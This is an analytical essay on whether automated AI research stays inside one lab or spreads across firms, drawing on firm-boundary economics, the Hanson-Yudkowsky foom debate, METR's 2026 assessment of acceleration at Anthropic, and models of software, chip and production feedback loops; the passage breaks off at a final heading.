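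GM had the same difficulty with the Fisher brothers. A lab can offer its staff shares and pay that they lose if they leave too soon, but another lab can always offer more.

Automation could reduce this problem. When an AI agent runs an experiment, the lab owns the agent's weights and the record of what it tried, and the agent can't leave for another employer. Knowledge that used to be in researchers' heads would then be in assets the lab controls. But a thief who copied those weights and records would get far more than a departing employee can remember, so the lab would also lose more if its security failed.

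### Which parts of the loop belong inside?

A lab has the most reason to keep work in-house when outsiders would have to see its research to help. This applies to its strongest models, unpublished methods, experiment records and decisions about what to try next. The lab can buy general training data from neutral suppliers and rent chips from cloud companies, as long as the contracts last long enough for it to finish the work it starts.

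A lab's research labour can therefore form a loop within the company, but the money and chips that sustain it come from outside customers, investors and cloud companies, any of whom can withdraw. The Windsurf, Cursor and Scale AI cases support this division only indirectly, since they concern coding products and labelled data, not automated research. They are better evidence of what labs fear. In all three, the trouble began when a rival bought a company or was about to, and the other labs mostly wanted to protect information, which they could not recover once it leaked.

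## Will AI agents make labs larger or smaller?

A lab has more reason to do research in-house when dealing with outsiders is expensive. AI agents could lower that cost, but they could also make large organisations cheaper to run. As Coase observed of the telephone, a technology that lowers both costs can lead a company to do either more or less of its work in-house, so the entity that contains the research loop might change during takeoff.

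### Cheaper markets

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could dramatically cut transaction costs by taking over work such as comparing prices, negotiating and monitoring contracts. An agent can approach many sellers at once and keep negotiating for months, because it uses computing power rather than a person's time. They expect significant shifts in what companies make themselves and what they buy, but do not forecast whether companies will shrink. They write mainly about consumers and online platforms. They also describe new problems that agents could create. For example, when applications take almost no effort to write, an employer can receive more than it can review. A lab that invited bids from outside research agents might have the same problem.

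*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) predicts smaller firms, at least in some fields. In a headless firm, a user states a goal, a thin layer of shared standards turns it into instructions and checks the results, and competing outside agents do the work. Shared standards reduce the number of connections needed. Linking every supplier's software to every other supplier's takes 45 links for 10 suppliers and 190 for 20. If each supplier connects once to a common standard instead, 20 suppliers need only 20 links.

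This gives two testable predictions. Adding a supplier should cost about the same whether the company has 10 or 100, and the cost of coordination per task should stay roughly level as the number of suppliers grows. So far Klein and Wieczorek offer only anecdotes from business software as support, and they founded a company that builds infrastructure for such arrangements.

They accept that AI also makes large companies easier to manage. Their case for smaller ones depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. In a fast-moving field, a company has to keep rewriting its internal tools, whereas a specialist can spread the cost of staying current over hundreds of clients. They therefore expect law, medicine and software to fragment, and steadier fields such as logistics to consolidate. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that sell complete AI products for work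 such as law or accounting, and predicts that customers will pay mainly for the parts that are hard for an agent to assemble from elsewhere.

The argument fits labs badly, although it seems to imply that they will break up because AI research changes very quickly. One of its premises is that a company's own AI tools fall behind because general-purpose models improve faster than the company can adapt them. A frontier lab makes those models and can use them first. It can also spread the cost of a better tool over its own agents, which at Anthropic already number in the tens of thousands.

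### Cheaper central control

The opposite prediction starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local, changes constantly and is hard to put into words. Hayek concluded that decisions had to stay with the people on the spot. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens both obstacles to central control, by making local knowledge easier to pass to the centre and easier to process there.

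They extend Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership to a headquarters with several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. A café is worth little without knowledge of its neighbourhood. If the manager cannot pass that knowledge on, she should own the café, because ownership gives her more reason to keep learning and headquarters could not use the café without her. But if AI can record what she knows, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and coordinate all the cafés.

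With two cafés, central ownership is sure to be better in the model if λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the original value that she could get without headquarters. If she could get a fifth of it alone, central ownership is sure to be better when coordination raises the value by more than 60%.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. Suppose each of nine café managers could get 40% of the value alone. If headquarters can handle only three cafés, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 4.5 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets it handle all nine, a factor above 1.5 is enough.

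Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their evidence comes from ordinary businesses, and much of it predates modern AI. In the 1980s, for example, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest US retailers' market share has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, though other changes in retailing could explain much of that.

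They also list forces that favour local decisions, including rare situations on which AI has little data. Local control may do better in periods of turbulence and innovation, and frontier AI research fits that description. However, this might mean that a lab gives its research teams or agents more freedom, not necessarily that it buys research from other companies.

Hadfield and Koh give another reason why larger firms could have an advantage. When one employee finds a better way of working, every colleague has to learn it, whereas a firm can copy an improvement to all of its agents. Each improvement is therefore worth more to a firm that runs more agents. If this effect is strong, the cost of producing one more unit should fall as a firm's agents do more work. However, copying spreads flaws as well as improvements. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model in which cheaper coordination causes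 a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

The share of a lab's research budget, excluding chips, that it spends on outside suppliers would be a better test of these predictions than its number of employees. A lab could halve its staff and still do more of its research in-house. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that companies that invest heavily in information technology have grown mainly in sales, not in staff, and Klein and Wieczorek expect large companies to manage with fewer people.

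### Skill and coordination

AI agents could make labs larger at some times and smaller at others. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together as a firm grows. In their worked example, output per worker is highest in a firm of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers, where *c* measures coordination. Human specialists have a *c* of 0.75, so their best firm size is 6. Greater competence raises output but doesn't change that size. At a *c* of 0.95, the best size would be 34. At 1 or above, adding workers always raises output per worker, so a single giant firm could take over a market.

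In the fuller model, firms may shrink at first because a human manager can do more with capable agents. Once AI coordination passes the threshold, the market can switch abruptly to a giant firm run largely by AI. That firm may later shrink as it needs fewer agents to supply the whole market. The model predicts that firm size will follow AI's ability to work in teams more closely than its scores on individual tasks.

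Agents could plausibly pass the threshold, because copies of one model share the same weights and can give each other a complete record of their work. But they coordinate poorly at present. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the test. More recently, OpenAI ran thousands of agents on open mathematical problems. Its researchers still found it hard to make the agents divide the work, because agents trained together tended to end up working separately.

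Imas and colleagues describe these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts. In their example, they also assume that any firm can run as many copies of the AI as it likes by paying for the computing power. That assumption may hold for ordinary companies that buy access to a model, but a frontier lab can keep its best model to itself.

### Evidence from legal work

Legal services offer some of the best data so far on whether AI moves work into or out of companies. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models a company that can either hire its own lawyers, at a fixed yearly cost, or pay an outside firm for each job. Suppose the in-house team costs $200,000 a year plus $200 per contract, and the outside firm charges $600 per contract. In-house is cheaper if the company has more than 500 contracts a year. If AI halves both in-house costs, that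 threshold falls to 200. But if AI also lets the outside firm halve its price to $300, the threshold returns to 500.

The theory alone therefore cannot show which way work will move, and the data show little movement. The share of privately employed US lawyers who worked outside the legal-services industry was 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. This is weak evidence about today's agents, which are much more capable than the AI of 2024. Clients also restrict lawyers' use of AI on some work because they worry about reliability and confidentiality. A lab would have similar worries about outside researchers, so cheap agents might not be enough to make it outsource its research.

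### Costs that remain

Agents make it cheaper to find a supplier and agree on terms, but someone still has to explain the task, check the work and take responsibility for the result.

In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) defines contextual transaction cost as the cost of making a task's background usable when one agent hands work to another, including what a summary leaves out, gradual changes in meaning and the effort of checking. Dividing work among agents is worthwhile only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and verification exceed these costs and the extra computing power and risk. In simulations of 8,000 tasks and in records of real agents at work, arrangements that imitated human teams often did worse when they added handovers that lost information, while arrangements in which agents shared a durable record did better.

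Liu's result is relevant to which work a lab keeps in-house, although Liu did not study companies. Inside a lab, one agent can give another the full code, experiment logs and failed attempts. A lab that sends the same task to an outsider has to remove whatever it wants to keep secret, which may be what the outsider needs. Better agents do not remove this problem, and it could matter more if agents inside the lab get better at using complete records.

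Checking can also become harder as more suppliers contribute. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, reusable tests limit the work when each part can be checked separately. When the parts affect each other, somebody may have to check every pair, so a project with 12 closely connected suppliers could need 66 checks, compared with 6 for a project with 4. Klein and Wieczorek expect their headless arrangement to fail in such cases. AI research may often be such a case, since a change to training data can alter whether a new training method helps.

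Responsibility also affects whether companies buy work from outside. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish the boundary where work changes hands from the accountability boundary, which marks who has to review the result, approve it and defend it afterwards. A company can hire an outside agent to extract figures from documents and still have to answer for the audit based on them. Hydari and Muzaffar predict that companies will buy work when the result is easy to check and responsibility can move to the supplier, and will otherwise keep control of review and approval. Many companies would do both, buying the simple parts and keeping the core. The paper illustrates the theory with cases from law, medicine and auditing but does not test it on data.

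The law makes it hard to pass responsibility to an agent. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not have foreseen or prevented. One remedy would be to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything the agent does. Another would be to make agents legal persons with assets a court could seize. Neither may be enough for a frontier lab, because a small supplier could not pay for the harm if its faulty work made a widely used model dangerous.

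### Buying research without revealing secrets

Agents might partly solve Arrow's problem that a buyer cannot value an idea without seeing it. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that two parties could commit their agents in advance to ask sensitive questions and disclose only the relevant answers. A job seeker could then learn about maternity leave without revealing that she was interested. Similarly, a lab's agent could examine a new training method on a sealed computer and report only whether it was worth the price. Unlike a human expert, the agent could then have its memory of the method erased.

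This would protect a seller who already had a finished idea, although a thorough test might need many chips and some of the lab's own code. Commissioned research is harder, because the outside agents have to know what the lab is working on. If they run on the supplier's computers, the lab has to send its secrets there. If they run on the lab's, the supplier has to trust the lab with its model's weights. A neutral host could hold both the secrets and the weights, but both sides would have to trust it.

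A lab can avoid much of this by buying only narrow tasks whose results can be checked automatically. For example, it could ask outside agents to make a standard piece of code run faster without changing its output, which would reveal little about its plans. It would be harder to ask them which of its failed experiments deserved another attempt. As agents get cheaper, labs are therefore more likely to outsource separate technical jobs than the decisions that connect them.

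### When the loop could spread across firms

Most of the loop could run through many firms only if outsiders could show cheaply that their ideas work at frontier scale. They could do this if small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones, but researchers still dispute whether they do. If they don't, only companies with huge numbers of chips could test the most important ideas.

Suppliers would also need models about as good as the labs' own. If labs kept their strongest models for internal use, the suppliers' agents would be weaker at research just when research ability mattered most. Openly available models could close that gap, but only if they stayed near the frontier.

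Secrets would have to become less valuable too. If rivals could rediscover a lab's methods or learn them some other way within weeks, the lab would lose little by sharing them with a supplier and could gain from the supplier's experience with other labs. Research might then become a market in which specialists improved data, code and training methods for several labs at once, and each lab's new models made all the specialists better. The feedback loop would then belong to a network of firms, even if each lab still decided what went into its own model and was responsible for the result.

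## Does one lab pull away from the rest?

One lab could outgrow all the others if it kept its best models and methods to itself, because its improvements could build on each other. Labs would tend to advance together if research ran through a market of specialist firms, since each lab's progress would help the others. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over which to expect in a series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement by an AI.

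### UberTool

Hanson started with ordinary tools, which people can use to improve other tools. These improvements can form a cycle, as when a workshop uses its lathes to make parts for better lathes. If the cycle is short and each tool greatly helps improve the next, the tools may improve very quickly for a while. Such bursts usually run out, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

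He then imagined an investor reading the business plan of a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that could improve each other, and it plans to spend millions pushing them through such a burst. It might sell a few minor patents but would keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers. Once its costs were low enough, it would emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

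The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. His team then built many of them. Their 1968 demonstration in San Francisco gave the public its first sight of a computer mouse, and also showed hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was years ahead of almost everyone in understanding a very general technology, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools.

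Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea. A team that keeps its work to itself has to find all the small insights on its own, and Hanson saw no reason why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would escape this problem.

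Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. A mouse makes a programmer more productive, but it does little to help her invent another improvement as large. He put most weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He thought it explained why Engelbart had not taken over the world as human brains had.

An automated research pipeline is much more recursive than Engelbart's office was, since a lab can put a new model to work on the next one almost immediately. It also weakens Hanson's argument about small insights, because a lab with tens of thousands of agents can try a great many minor changes and so has something like a community of builders inside one company. The agents are an imperfect substitute for that community, since copies of a model tend to fail on the same problems, and agents working on AI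 research learn little about what users in other industries need.

### Whether improvements travel

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Its lead tends to be larger when competitors have very different resources, when winning once helps a company win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Leaks, shared standards and shareholdings in each other's companies reduce the lead. So does buying inputs from each other, because a winner then shares its gains with its suppliers. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, so they disagreed mainly about which conditions AI would meet.

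AI labs today face some conditions that help a leader pull away and some that help rivals keep up. Revenue from a successful model pays for the chips that train the next, which favours the leading lab. But Anthropic also pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for data centres, so a rival benefits from its success.

Yudkowsky expected advances in AI to leak out much less than good ideas in farming and industry, which had spread widely. The AI systems of 2008 had such different designs that he found it hard to imagine any two of them trading what they had learned. An AI that found a better way to think could apply it to itself at once, but would have trouble selling it to an AI built on other code. Even two AIs with the same design might each form their own concept of an apple and build further ideas on it, until their thoughts were effectively in different languages. He therefore expected improvements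 to stay where they were made and compound there. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had with cars and computers, and sharing to become easier as a result.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about 15 years after their predictions, judges Hanson the clear winner on this point. Almost all leading AI systems are now neural networks, mostly transformers, so a better transformer helps with speech, images and language. People can even combine two models with the same architecture and training data by averaging their weights.

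The review also faults Yudkowsky for treating computing power as much less important than algorithms. He had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's. An AI like that could improve unnoticed in somebody's basement, but one that needs a huge number of chips has to get them from other people. Some of Yudkowsky's other predictions were better, such as that AI would arrive before computer emulations of human brains.

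These results show that improvements can transfer between AI systems, but they don't show that labs will allow it. The review notes that AI work builds on other AI work so easily that many people worried about safety want all such research done in secret. Shared designs have removed the technical barrier that Yudkowsky relied on. The remaining barrier is secrecy, which labs choose and can only partly enforce.

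### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

None of this shows how fast a real lab is improving. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

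The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to merge many benchmarks into one scale. Combining benchmarks helps because any single one stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The scale has no natural unit, so a model that scores 10 points more is not necessarily 10% better. Anthropic's version uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with those Epoch publishes.

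METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions METR could have made about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Drawing on other evidence too, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

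Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one sudden step in spring 2026 and no lasting change in pace. That argument no longer works once the newer internal models are included, and an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rises to about 1.9. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as the others by using the date when most of Anthropic's employees got access to them.

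Readers cannot check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where they depended on omitted material, so the redactions limit what outsiders can verify more than they undermine METR's judgement.

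They also bear on the old debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. If another lab could speed up by reading a description of Anthropic's methods, the methods must work outside the company that developed them, as Hanson expected. But Anthropic has been able to hide them at least for a while, and that is enough for Yudkowsky's local takeoff if the lab improves quickly enough before others learn the methods.

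### The Mythos jump

A lab can also move ahead for reasons other than AI improving itself. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend on the company's internal index. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was roughly five months ahead of it.

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people responsible told the company in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time, which were from an earlier, less capable generation. Anthropic admitted that it could not support this publicly because the details were sensitive. At the time, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration driven by Anthropic might be beginning, but that it was too early to tell.

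The size of the jump depended heavily on where the analysis began. Anthropic calculated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change started with its model Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it started with the next one, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend. A smaller model need not match a larger one, but this is still a reason not to base a new trend on a single model's result.

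If Anthropic's account is right, the jump supports the part of Yudkowsky's view that says a few insights can put a single project well ahead, but not the part about compounding. Engelbart's team also had insights that others lacked, but it never had a way to use them to produce new ones faster.

### How much of the speed comes from AI?

The acceleration METR measured lasted longer than the Mythos jump, and METR explained it differently. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Taken literally, that guess means AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's earlier pace. Without AI, Anthropic would have improved at about 1.2 times that pace.

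The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more of them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers would have to be for progress to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from training with more computing power and from finding methods that get more out of it. Suppose computing power contributes 1 unit of progress a year and better methods contribute 2. If computing power still contributes 1, methods have to contribute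 5 to double the total from 3 to 6, which is 2.5 times as much as before.

Better methods in turn need both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips does not grow faster, research labour has to increase by a factor of 2.5 squared, or about six. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then raises the figure to around ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

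In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence because people answered by choosing an emoji. Still, a gain of that size is closer to the fivefold gain that Redwood Research guessed would double progress than to the roughly fortyfold gain that Anthropic's spring estimate implied would be needed. Kwa (2026), also at METR, reached a more cautious result from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's staff merge. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output if the code is as good as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

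Yudkowsky's argument requires an acceleration caused by AI, which Engelbart's team lacked. But Anthropic's loop still depends on people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described early signs of this. In September, METR tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, even though the model was a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026).

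Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that the speedup could compound, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of data is a weak basis for that extrapolation, which also would not show that only one lab would reach superintelligence.

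### The rest of the field

METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep, and 1.4 might then be closer to the truth for Anthropic too. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other labs' scores are a weaker measure of real ability and Anthropic's record is the better guide to how fast AI is improving.

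Both readings treat the gap as a problem of measurement, but Anthropic may really have sped up more than its rivals. That still wouldn't mean it was pulling away, because each figure compares a group of models with its own past. A lab that goes from 10 points a year to 19 has accelerated 1.9-fold. A rival that goes from 19 to 26.6 has accelerated only 1.4-fold but is still improving faster. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so some of its acceleration may have been catching up.

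Other evidence points to faster progress across the field. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability, including its own index, clearly accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in 2024. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, that September, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of a comparable model. The idea gave OpenAI a lead of a few months and then raised everyone's rate of progress, as Hanson expected. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

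More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizons of public models were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). Tadepalli used 131 days for the period since 2023, but the comparison is rough because METR has added new and harder tasks.

The leading labs are also close together. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, a record score of 174, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days after Fable's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a separate index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as recently as 28 October, when only selected users could try the model. A lab taking off alone would not keep losing the lead like this, unless outsiders could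 not test its best models.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from Chinese labs such as Moonshot and are some months behind the leading labs' models. Any company with enough chips can start from them, which limits how far the rest of the world can fall behind in software. But such a company lacks the leading labs' unpublished methods and newest models, so it may follow the leaders without ever overtaking them.

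### Months behind and points behind

When AI progress is faster, a lag of the same number of months leaves a lab further behind in capability. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a lab six months behind trails by about 7 points. If both labs followed the same path 1.9 times as fast, a six-month lag would be a gap of about 13 points. The gap in points would almost double, although the second lab would still reach every level six months after the first.

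Suppose two labs both improve by 14 points a year, with the follower 7 points behind, and the leader then speeds up to 26.6 points a year. How far the leader pulls ahead depends on whether the follower speeds up too.

| The follower speeds up | Gap after six months | Gap after a year | Time behind after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 7 points | 7 points | About 3 months |
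| Six months later | 13 points | 13 points | 6 months |
| Never | 13 points | 20 points | About 9 months |

"Time behind" is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In the last case, this measure understates the gap, because the follower, if it kept its own current speed, would need about 17 months to reach the leader's current level.

For the first six months, a takeoff at one lab can't be distinguished by scores from the start of a takeoff across the field, because the other labs haven't had time to copy the leader. Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025, so by November 2026 its rivals had had about a year, and OpenAI's best public models were level with Anthropic's. This counts against a single-lab takeoff among the top labs, but it doesn't show that companies with far fewer chips can keep up.

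A follower that copies the leader with a constant delay might still fall further behind if progress keeps accelerating. In Chan and colleagues' forecast, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Suppose a follower copies everything the leader does, exactly 4.5 months late. When the leader completes its first doubling, its software is twice as good as the follower's. When the leader completes its seventh, after 16 months, the follower is only halfway through its fourth, and the leader's software is about 11 times as good.

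This is a stronger argument for a local takeoff than the one Yudkowsky made in 2008, because it does not depend on AIs being unable to share what they learn. But it assumes that the delay stays the same while everything else gets faster. If AI agents also get faster at working out what a rival has done, or at finding the same method independently, the delay could shrink along with the doubling time. Some of the delay may be hard to shorten, such as the months a follower needs to do its own training run or obtain more chips.

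Public scores can't show whether one lab is pulling away, because labs use their models before they release them. METR wrote its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic published them with the model's documentation on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later. At 26.6 points a year, scores rise by 3 to 4 points in seven weeks, not much less than the 5 points by which Fable 5.2 beat the previous public record. Anthropic's rivals also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

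To tell whether one lab or the whole field is taking off, METR or another evaluator would need to run the same tests on unreleased models at several labs and date each model from its first internal use. If one lab were pulling away, its rivals would fall further behind in both test scores and months, and would stay behind even after they had time to copy its methods. The evaluator would also need to find out how much of the leader's progress relied on ideas from elsewhere. If the leader slowed sharply whenever other labs stopped publishing or new recruits stopped bringing in ideas, it would only be the fastest member of an accelerating field, even if its models were a year ahead.

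## How far does growth depend on the wider economy?

Even a lab a year ahead of its rivals depends on other companies for chips and electricity, and on customers and investors for the money to buy them. These outsiders may only support the lab's growth, or they may be part of what is taking off.

### Improvement without a self

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that AI research could become fully automated, and extremely fast, without any single AI that improves itself. AI researchers develop training methods, build benchmarks, search for better network designs and design chips. Drexler argued that separate programs could take over these tasks one at a time, because the tasks are only loosely connected and none of them needs a system that can do everything.

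Drexler calls these tasks services, meaning tasks performed for a client, which can be a person or another program. One service would be developing new services. He wrote that improvement in such an arrangement is "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents".

A development service might train a translation program, test it and release a version that can't modify itself or build other AI. When users found errors, the service would collect reports from every copy and train a replacement. Developers of self-driving cars can learn in this way from millions of miles of driving a day, whereas a car that modified only itself would learn only from its own trips.

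Drexler also argued that treating all the services together as one agent would not make any of them simpler. Developers would have the extra work of integrating them tightly and making the whole act by itself. A company with the technology to build such an agent would find it easier to use that technology to speed up its ordinary research.

*The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a later restatement of this view, gives an example from the history of deep learning. For each new family of networks, researchers once worked out by hand the calculations for adjusting the weights during training. Theano, free software from the University of Montreal, automated this work. Together with large datasets and graphics chips, Theano and its successors set off the deep-learning boom. The software, the data and the chips came from different organisations.

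Today's research agents look less like Drexler's collection of specialised programs, since a lab can use copies of one general-purpose model for most of the work. But his account also allows for all the services to run inside one company. It is therefore an argument against treating a single model as the thing that takes off, and it leaves open whether that thing is a lab's research pipeline or something larger.

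### Software, chips and factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a more definite reason to look beyond the lab. It distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, improves the quality of its chips or increases the number of them.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Time for one turn | Organisations involved | Chance that it accelerates alone |
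|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research and engineering | About 3 months for a new model, much less for changes made after training | One lab can be enough | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design for better chips | Many months | Labs and semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | About 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years | Much of the industrial economy | About 80% |

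A manufacturer can start printing a new chip design within weeks. But Davidson and colleagues estimate that, at recent rates of growth, it takes about a year to print as many AI chips as already exist. A better design therefore takes about that long to provide most of the computing power that AI runs on.

Ord says that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would be much slower and could take decades. A new chip design can often use existing machines, whereas a new kind of lithography needs new machines and factories fitted out for them. Davidson and colleagues accept that some parts of each loop are this slow, but think the faster parts produce most of the gains. They also expect AI to shorten the delays.

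They expect labs to automate software research first, partly because a lab has direct access to its own workflows and can generate the data it needs. But much of the knowledge behind chip research belongs to specialists at other companies, who pass it on from master to apprentice. To automate their work, a lab would have to hire them or persuade their employers to record what they know, and those employers would have good reason to fear giving it away.

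The percentages are rough guesses that leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. Still, there is reason to think the slower loops are more likely to keep accelerating. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, as long as raw materials hold out. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate. For chips, historical data suggest that each doubling of all research inputs has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, though the figure for research labour alone would be lower. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of only 1.2 doublings for each doubling of research labour, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

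The loop that fits inside one company is therefore the fastest, but it also has the weakest evidence that it would keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reached physical limits, which is equivalent to four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chips could add two more such jumps, and making more chips could add about another two without using energy from space.

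### When the loops reinforce each other

Feedback loops that are each too weak to make growth accelerate can do so together. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy with several research sectors and two kinds of feedback between them. Technological feedback occurs when progress in one sector helps research in another; for example, better chips can run more AI researchers. Economic feedback occurs when AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

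As a simplified example, suppose that each doubling of cumulative research brings 0.6 doublings of software quality, 0.3 doublings of chip quality, and enough money for 0.2 doublings of the number of chips. The amount of AI labour depends on all three multiplied together, so it doubles 1.1 times, and the next doubling of research takes about 7% less time than the last. Without the extra money, AI labour would double only 0.9 times, and the next doubling of research would take about 7% longer than the last. With software improvements alone, it would take about 32% longer.

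In this example, a lab could do all the software research and still not contain the whole loop that accelerates. If it lost either its customers or the chip designers, its progress would slow. But if software alone brought 1.2 doublings, the lab's own loop would accelerate, and the other loops would only add to its speed. Whether takeoff needs the wider economy therefore depends largely on how many doublings software alone brings, which researchers have not yet measured precisely.

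In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that growth became infinite within six years if AI did all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. A small amount of automation outside the labs could therefore matter a great deal. But six years is also long enough to build new chip factories, so the result is weak evidence of what a lab could do by itself in one year. The strength of the economic feedback is especially uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues, who model a similar loop, say future research should measure whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration.

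### Learning from users

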